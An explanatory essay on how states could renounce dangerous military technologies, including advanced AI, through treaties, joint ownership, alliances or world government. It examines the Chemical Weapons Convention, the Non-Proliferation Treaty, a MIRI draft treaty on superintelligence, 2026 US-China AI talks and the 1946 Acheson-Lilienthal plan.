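# Treaties, consortia, alliances and world government as ways to renounce dangerous military technologies

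## What it means to renounce a military technology, and which institutions could enforce it

A state renounces a military technology when it commits not to use it, not to hold it, or not to develop it. Governments have made such commitments since at least 1868, when a group of mostly European powers agreed in the St Petersburg Declaration to give up small exploding bullets. Later agreements cover poison gas, biological weapons and nuclear weapons in orbit, and researchers now propose similar ones for advanced AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists arms-control agreements from 1868 onwards, and none older than the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provides for checking compliance. Because a promise alone gives weak protection, there is interest in institutions that could enforce these commitments: treaties with inspectors, jointly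 owned bodies, military alliances and, in the boldest plans, a world government.

### Why rivals build weapons that neither wants

Two rivals may both build a weapon even if both would prefer a world without it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this to the absence of any authority above states that could enforce a bargain between them. On this account, the fear of being the only one disarmed drives states hardest. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) but never considered the fourth, in which neither builds. The memorandum recommended building because two railways would waste money, but a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off.

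*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns numerical payoffs to the choices of two states deciding whether to pause work on the most capable AI systems. The same structure fits any weapon. State A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A builds** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan assigns each state a value of 1 for surviving. Strategic control is worth 4 in total, which the two states split equally unless one builds alone and takes it all. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10% if neither builds, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Building subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and holding back subtracts 0.2. A lone builder's expected payoff is therefore 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose these values to show the mechanism, and no evidence determines them.

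A and B face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If B renounces the technology, A gets 3.2 by building it and 2.5 by renouncing it. If B builds, A gets 1.0 by building and 0.6 by renouncing. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1.0 each, although they would have gotten 2.5 each if both had renounced.

Verification means checking that the parties do what they promised, by inspection, measurement or intelligence. In this game, it makes the 3.2 payoff from cheating uncertain. Suppose a state that builds in secret faces a probability *q* that its rival finds out while there is still time to respond. The rival then starts building too, since 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheat's payoff also drops to 1.0. Cheating is now worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which falls below 2.5 once *q* passes about 0.32. Inspectors can therefore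 deter cheating without catching most cheats. But at that threshold a secret programme still succeeds about 68% of the time, and a leader who misjudges the odds may go ahead anyway.

Inspection also has a cost, and neither state will accept one above the 1.5 it gains from the pact. In Gan's example, adequate inspection initially costs each state about 0.86. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster, and inspectors have less time to find it. By month 24, adequate inspection would cost each state 1.8, so both would rather race.

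Joint ownership could lower the 3.2 payoff from going alone in a different way. If states hand their plants to a common body, a member that wants the weapon for itself has to start from scratch against an organisation with a long lead. That lengthens breakout, the process of leaving or breaking an agreement and building the weapon before others can respond. In Gan's model, doubling the breakout time halves the inspection needed. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that inspection becomes less intrusive, because states should no longer have national facilities whose activities inspectors must judge. If the common body's lead pushed the value of going alone below 2.5, the temptation to cheat on a partner who complies would disappear. But joint ownership also creates a danger that the table does not include, since a state could take over the common body and gain the 3.2 payoff.

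Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute that a state would be tempted to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while its rival holds back. They score mutual restraint at 10 for each state, a race at 1 for each, a lone racer at 2 and a lone abstainer at 0. The lone racer scores low because, in their view, even the winner risks war with a nuclear-armed rival, loss of control over the system, and a collapse of checks and balances at home. This is a trust dilemma, or what Jervis calls a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters who eat well only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. On these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is better than one in nine. Verification is then easier, since it only has to reassure states that already want to comply.

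The disagreement depends on what a lone winner would gain, which nobody has measured. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, which is less reassuring than their table, a US government that saw a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China would build it if the United States did not, would build it. Jervis gives another reason for caution, which is that even leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors.

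According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), no outside actor forces states to comply with arms control, and they generally rely on reciprocity, in which each side keeps its promise because the other can retaliate. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a single violation involving a sufficiently powerful technology might leave the victim unable to retaliate at all.

### Giving up use, possession or development

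The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but let states go on making and storing them. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. An army that still has a weapon can break out of a ban on its use overnight. If the army has destroyed its stock, rivals have time to respond while it makes more, and they have even longer if it never did the research.

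A promise not to develop a military technology gives the most warning, but it is also the hardest to check. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast it with a limit on deployment, such as the superpowers' agreement in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Violations of a development ban are also harder to remedy once discovered, because a state can match a rival's deployment faster than it can start a programme of research and testing.

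Much of the difficulty in renouncing a military technology comes from dual use, meaning that the technology has both civilian and military uses. Weaponisation, which means turning a capability into a usable weapon or deciding to use it as one, can take little more than ordinary civilian work. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within a few hours. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and many others were predicted to be far more toxic. The company did not make weapons, and it ran the search almost as an afterthought. A ban on development broad enough to cover that search could also cover much of drug discovery.

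Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so the label alone is of little use to a negotiator. They separate two properties, distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses) and integration (how deeply the technology runs through the armed forces and the economy). War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* illustrates both with a missile silo and a fermenter. The silo is large, immobile and easy to recognize. The fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological agent, and the building around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

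According to *Dual Use Deception*, low distinguishability means that states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections, and high integration means that those inspections expose more of what a state or firm has good reason to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the state that allows it.

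AI does badly on both counts. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI as a whole will probably fail, but they expect a ban confined to superintelligence to do better, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on its product. They concede that cheaper training, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the argument. Commercial developers also use very large data centres, so the building alone does not reveal its purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a cruder ban on everything above a threshold of computing power, because it would be easier to police than a ban on particular uses. States would have to accept that such a ban also forbids some harmless work.

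### Who holds the capability afterwards

The institutions on offer differ most in who still has the capability once the renunciation takes effect.

Under a treaty of prohibition, nobody holds the prohibited capability. States limit themselves by a common set of rules, sometimes checked by an inspectorate, and each keeps its remaining facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty of this kind, intended to stop anyone from building the technology. In a consortium, several states own and run the capability through a joint body and promise not to develop the technology separately. An alliance, on the model of NATO, is a standing organisation of states pledged to defend one another. An allied group holds the capability and may protect members who go without weapons of their own. A world government is a single authority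 that has the final say over the use of force everywhere and holds whatever capability remains. Critics of all these arrangements would leave control with individual nations.

Surveys of institutions for AI usually sort them by task instead. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models, one each for scientific consensus, standards, access to the technology and safety research. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes seven. Sorting by task can group very different institutions together. Ho and colleagues' precedents for the access model include both Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and the Atomic Development Authority, a proposed body that would have held dangerous nuclear technology after the Second World War.

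Emery-Xu and colleagues classify governance by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules apply to a technology's development, its proliferation to new holders, or its deployment.

| Stage | Professions and firms enforce | States enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Professional limits on research, as for recombinant DNA in 1975 | Technology caps; Biological Weapons Convention | International verification; Chemical Weapons Convention |
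| Proliferation | Publication norms | Non-proliferation regime; Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | International monopoly; the failed atomic plan of 1946 |
| Deployment | Soft law, such as professional standards | National standards, including pledges on first use | International regulation; World Trade Organization |

Most of these options are unworkable when the technology could shift the balance of power. Professional disapproval does not stop a defence ministry, and a government that restrains only its own firms may lose a race to a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues think only four options are potentially viable for states' military sectors.

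Non-proliferation with norms of use, called NPT+, is named after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A few powers keep the technology and agree on how to use it, while all other states go without it and receive civilian benefits in return. This is legally a treaty regime, but only the other states renounce possession, and the technology that the few powers keep stays under national control.

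Verifiable limits also bind the great powers. States may enforce the limits themselves, or an international body may do so, for instance by making large AI training runs impossible without its permission. This option corresponds to the treaty of prohibition, at least for anything above the limits.

An international monopoly matches the consortium if several states actually govern it. The taxonomy's definition is broader and covers any single actor with exclusive control, including one that gained it by accident.

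In de facto hegemony, one actor gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. This resembles world government only in that a single actor holds the technology. Other states would not have consented to the arrangement, and the hegemon would not have renounced any technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues rate NPT+ as the most feasible of the four options because it has the strongest precedent and leaves the great powers' position intact. Leaving that position intact also limits what NPT+ can do, because keeping the technology from others will not make it safe if the states that have it still gain by taking risks against one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which option would work best for AI.

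The taxonomy has no separate category for alliances. It includes them mainly as security guarantees, under which a small state can forgo a weapon because a powerful protector offers it more safety than its own arms would. Emery-Xu and colleagues also imagine the United States and the European Union pooling their resources until no other power could catch up, but they treat this as a kind of monopoly. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats an alliance as a separate institution, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop advanced AI. A separate category is useful because an alliance changes the payoffs only among its members. The table above still applies between the alliance and a rival outside it.

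Supporters of the different forms disagree over three questions of fact. The first, on which both consortia and alliances depend, is whether shared decisions make weaponisation less likely. Requiring several independent governments to agree may block a decision or only delay it. The second, which matters most for treaties, is whether major powers keep promises to give up weapons they find useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case where one did so without a ready substitute. The third is how a new body with real power over a technology could be corrupted, whether by a member that captures it for its own ends or by officials who exceed their powers.

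## The case for a treaty: states give up the technology and check one another

Supporters of treaties say their main advantage is that they can bind rivals as well as friends. States that distrust each other will not run a laboratory together or put their forces under a joint command, but they may accept the same prohibitions and let inspectors verify compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several nuclear arms treaties while keeping missiles aimed at each other.

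A treaty that bans a weapon also avoids creating a new holder who might misuse it or make a mistake with it. The risk of a mistake matters a lot to people who think nobody can yet build superintelligence safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. They argue that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to make an advanced AI's goals match human values. On that view, a superintelligence built by a committee of nations would be about as dangerous as one built by a company.

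Supporters add that a treaty leaves sovereignty largely intact. Members keep their armies, courts and industries, giving up only the forbidden activity and the right to turn inspectors away from certain places. They may not need a central authority. The MIRI team points out that under the American and Soviet treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles, each party was responsible for carrying out its own obligations and verifying the other's compliance. Governments can also withdraw from most arms treaties, which makes it easier for them to join but weakens their commitment.

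### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is the fullest working example of such a treaty. It bans the use, possession and development of a whole class of weapons and applies the same rules to great powers and small states. It has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. By 2025 the convention had 193 members. Egypt and North Korea had never signed it, and Israel had signed but not ratified it.

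The convention deals with dual use by defining a chemical weapon according to its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research on protection, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine plants can therefore stay open, and the ban already covers nerve agents that nobody has yet invented. Three schedules list chemicals for closer monitoring, from agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, to chemicals such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk.

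Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare what chemical weapons it has and where they are, list its production facilities, and submit a plan for destroying both. It must also declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, and update that information every year. Inspectors then visit the storage sites, check the stocks against the declaration and seal them.

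The original members had to destroy 1% of their weapons in the most dangerous category within three years of the convention's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. Members can grant extensions of up to five years. The stages meant that neither of the two big holders had to disarm far ahead of the other. Inspectors stay on site while a destruction plant is running.

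Routine inspections cover civilian industry. OPCW teams visit declared plants at short notice and check that each plant makes what its owner reported and has not diverted listed chemicals. They have made thousands of these visits. But routine inspections don't reach undeclared plants, and a state that wants to cheat will not declare the plant where it does so.

The convention fills that gap with challenge inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 states, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused do not vote.

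This voting rule makes it much harder for council members to protect an ally from a challenge inspection. Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, whereas 14 members can block a decision on most other matters of substance because those need two thirds of the council in favour.

Once inspectors arrive, the convention is meant to limit what they learn beyond the matter in dispute. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and bargain over which rooms the team enters, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. This is a practical answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem of monitoring that reveals too little or too much. But it slows the inspection, because the host can take up to 108 hours after the team lands to let it inside the site. Inspectors may watch the exits in the meantime.

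A strong right of inspection is worth little if nobody is willing to use it, and no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Supporters can argue that the threat of one deterred some cheating, which is possible but hard to show. Governments also had reasons to hold back. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its intelligence, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may invite a challenge in return.

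### What the convention has achieved, and where it failed

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, so the two former rivals had more than nine tenths of the total. Both missed the original 2007 deadline for destroying their stockpiles and the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline, and with that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed. Members also declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have seen most of them destroyed.

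This is a remarkable result for a treaty between states that had spent decades preparing to use these weapons on each other. But it is weaker evidence that treaties can work for weapons armies still want, because both powers had come to see their chemical arsenals as more of a burden than an asset.

A member can lie in its declaration, as Syria did. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared had left the country by the middle of 2014, but it had not declared everything. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had also dropped chlorine on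 Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

Inspectors had recorded gaps in Syria's declaration for years, so detection was only part of the problem. Russia, Syria's ally, ended the joint investigation in 2017 with a veto in the UN Security Council. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021. Inspectors gained freer access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and the OPCW has since said it may need to examine more than 100 sites.

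Russia's case shows a different weakness. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified the end of Russia's declared stockpile, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, and the OPCW confirmed which chemical it was. A similar agent poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies all of this. Its most visible penalty within the OPCW was failing to win re-election to the Executive Council in November 2023.

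The inspection system was good at finding and destroying tonnes of weapons, but it could not find the small quantities needed for an assassination, and its members had no strong way to punish a permanent member of the Security Council. How much such failures matter for another technology depends on how much harm a small violation can do. A few grams of nerve agent can kill several people but cannot win a war, whereas the MIRI team considers a single superintelligence, built by anyone, comparable in danger to a large thermonuclear exchange.

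### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which negotiates the details with each state separately. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

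The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes, the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four failures in half a century is a good record if the aim is to slow the spread of a weapon, but a ban on superintelligence would have to do better.

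### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The MIRI draft follows the Chemical Weapons Convention in forbidding everyone, including the leading powers, to develop the technology. It also borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty by offering members supervised access to the civilian technology and denying that access to non-members.

The draft's central measure is a limit on training, the process of adjusting an AI model's internal numbers until it performs well. The MIRI team would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. It is stricter about post-training, the further training of an existing model, because many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them.

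The last column below shows how long the work would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed. That is the largest group of chips that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored sites.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 1 week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval in advance, with monitoring | 1 week to 2 years |
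| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 2 years |
| Post-training over 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Over 10 weeks |

The ban would have covered much of the industry even when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. The team deliberately set the limit low because better methods keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of computation. The draft allows exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

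A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and estimate the computing power the run would need. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that it used only techniques on an approved list, and they could not take data or storage devices away. The treaty's technical staff could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

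The MIRI draft also reverses the burden of proof by presuming that anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids having to establish what a large training run is for, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention the rules for a chemical depend on its purpose.

#### Inspecting chips instead of code

The obvious objection is that software is much harder to inspect than chemicals. An inspector can sample the tanks, pipes and residues at a nerve agent plant, but anyone can copy a program in minutes and hide it on a small drive. The MIRI team replies that inspectors should look for the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers.

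Under the draft, each member has 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. The member then gives the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days. A member needs approval to move chips and must give 14 days' notice. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so a member can't keep working chips by reporting them as broken.

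Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The draft therefore relies on intelligence agencies and police to trace sales, look for unexplained power consumption and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because the tamper-resistant devices that might report on a chip's use remotely are still at an early stage.

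This is a good answer as long as dangerous capabilities require large amounts of computing power, but the draft is weak against small clusters. A group of 16 chips, too small to require registration, could exceed the post-training limit in about 73 days at full speed, or about five months at half speed.

Better training methods make the problem worse by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The MIRI team cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train today would take the same chips about 81 days two years from now, and nine days four years from now. Ordinary computers would eventually be enough, and the team does not want a treaty that monitors those.

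This is why the draft also restricts research that would make general AI models more capable or defeat the inspections, although it calls restricting research normally a bad idea. Perhaps a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, collect intelligence and reward whistleblowers. Inspectors at approved training runs would look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

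These research limits are the least convincing part of the verification plan. Inspectors cannot track ideas as they can equipment, and interviews can reveal only some of what researchers know. The team's own example shows how much one missed discovery could matter. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

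#### Who decides

The draft sets up an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to run inspections and propose changes to the rules. The council appoints the technical body's director-general to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. The council's own initiatives require consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

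This double veto favours restraint on training runs, because either power can stop a run, but it could hinder inspections. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but has the council approve them. If the consensus rule applies there too, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, which the convention's 31-vote rule prevents. The MIRI team also expects each power to rely heavily on its own intelligence services, and the draft protects their right to monitor.

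#### States that refuse to join

A ban that some states ignore may only change who builds the technology first. The MIRI team accepts this and estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

They answer that very few states could hold out against both powers at once. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Non-members would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them, and perhaps economic sanctions. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has barred members from trading some listed chemicals with non-members since 2000. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign as a state. The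 team suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If a state went ahead anyway, whether or not it had joined the treaty, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then take what the draft calls protective actions to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording is broad enough to cover sabotage or a military attack. The draft also includes a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary protective actions.

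The reply is persuasive for a medium-sized state that depends on imported chips, but not for the United States or China, because nobody could safely attack either and each could build quickly. The draft leaves existing chips in use, which shortens the breakout time. The MIRI team estimates that if members instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the team judged that demand too costly to be politically realistic.

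They also acknowledge that the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. The team considers this abuse a smaller danger than the present course, which they think could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They would keep the ban until the technology is made safe, possibly for decades. One possible condition for lifting it is a single AI project under global monitoring, so even this treaty might end in something close to a consortium.

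The greatest obstacle is that the governments that would have to join the treaty do not want it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that "there does not yet exist the political will" for it, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. The paper therefore proposes building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between governments.

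### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China took a small step of that kind in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

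The first exchange had already happened that month, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

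The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a dialogue expected in Shenzhen in November, in which the two countries would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in the city on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a different agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

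China's published account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the article contains no military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions a session of the dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") (2026), an opinion article published on November 24, still listed the next session as due that month.

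If Bessent's account is right, the two powers have made a promise about use, with no declarations, inspections or penalties. The promise does not limit which AI systems either may build or own. It resembles the Geneva Protocol of 1925 more than the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it may be even harder to check, since outsiders can detect poison gas after an attack. An inspector would need access to the other side's command system to tell whether a human approved a strike and had time to think about it.

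Both governments are still competing to build the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Under the MIRI draft, the two powers would track chips together, whereas the United States now restricts China's access to stay ahead. Bessent told interviewers that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and AsiaOne reported that the competition would not affect the pledge. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have import duties and a tariff truce to settle.

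## The case for joint ownership: the atomic energy plan of 1946

Under a treaty, each state keeps its own facilities, and inspectors have to judge what it does with them. In early 1946, a group of advisers to the US State Department concluded that this could not work for atomic energy. They proposed that an international body own and run the dangerous mines and plants. A revised version of their plan became American policy, but the Soviet Union rejected it and it never took effect.

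In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew the monopoly would not last. That November they joined Britain and Canada in calling for international control, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to achieve it. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee took advice from a five-member board under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The board included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

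### Why the board gave up on inspection

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that they had first looked for an inspection system that could enforce a ban on atomic weapons. They unanimously concluded that no such system could provide security while nations ran their own atomic plants.

Much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb. A reactor that supplies heat or electricity can also make plutonium. A government that has promised to use its reactor only for power still has the plutonium, and other governments have only its promise that it won't use the plutonium in a bomb.

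Inspectors would therefore have to follow the material from the mine to the finished product, since no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs. Inspectors would have to check the staff as well as the meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

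Recruiting inspectors would also be hard, because the best scientists would not want to spend their careers checking other people's plants for signs of cheating. Without those scientists, the agency would soon fall behind the people it was watching, and its inspectors would not know to look for machines based on principles they had never heard of.

National rivalry worried the board most. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, countries would compete for uranium and for plants they could quickly turn to making weapons, and each would suspect the others of cheating. That suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes. Every question an inspector asked an engineer would imply that the host government was lying. Sooner or later someone would bribe or threaten an inspector, or one side would claim that this had happened.

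The board was too pessimistic about staffing, since the IAEA and the OPCW have found enough capable inspectors to visit nuclear and chemical plants for decades. Its view of disputes was more accurate. OPCW inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration, but Russia protected its ally from the consequences.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with an international staff. The authority would do all the work that could lead directly to a bomb and leave the rest to nations.

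| Activity | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority, which would own or lease every useful deposit |
| Separating uranium and making plutonium | The Authority, in its own plants |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Small research reactors and radioactive isotopes | Nations and firms, under licence |
| Power reactors that cannot easily make bomb material | Nations and firms, under licence, after several years |

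Licence holders would lease "denatured" fuel from the Authority, which would contaminate it so that it still worked in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. The board left the licensed activities to nations partly because it thought they would never accept a complete international monopoly. The movement for world government that grew after the war wanted states to give up much more.

The Authority would study atomic explosives, although the board did not plan for it to stockpile bombs. The research was meant to keep it ahead of every nation, so that it would be the first to know if a new material or method became dangerous. It could then move that activity from the list it licensed to the list it reserved for itself. The research would also have made the Authority the world's best-informed bomb designer, which the board considered safer than leaving that knowledge to competing nations.

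### Why an unauthorised mine would be a warning

Joint ownership makes cheating easier to recognize. Suppose a foreign geologist sees trucks leaving a new uranium mine. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out where the ore goes before they can tell whether the nation is cheating. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is a violation, whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light". The same rule would apply to a reactor that makes plutonium or a plant that separates uranium.

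This avoids the need to judge a state's purpose, a need that makes dual-use technology so hard to control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a factory may hold a chemical depends on what it is for, whereas under the board's plan "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The warning would also come early, because mining is the first step towards a bomb. A state that hid its mine would still have to hide every later stage, and the board thought an effort large enough to matter would be impossible to conceal.

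The Authority would still need some inspectors. Its geologists would have the right to enter any region and to return when they learned more about where uranium occurs. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expects systematic inspection only for raw materials. The Authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors mainly to give technical help, and would notice more than police could. In Gan's game, this would raise the chance of catching a cheat without a matching rise in the cost of inspection.

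The argument is good, but it requires a clear line between forbidden and permitted work. Uranium can be a by-product of mining for other metals, so a mine that produces it is not an obvious sign of a violation. Inspectors would again have to check what happened to the ore.

### What would happen if a state seized a plant

The plan also created the danger that a country might seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The board admitted that no international guard could stop a powerful state from doing this. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize the plants on theirs.

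The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs. The board estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war. In Gan's game, a state gains from cheating only if its rival does not build too. Spreading out the plants was meant to ensure that the rival could build too.

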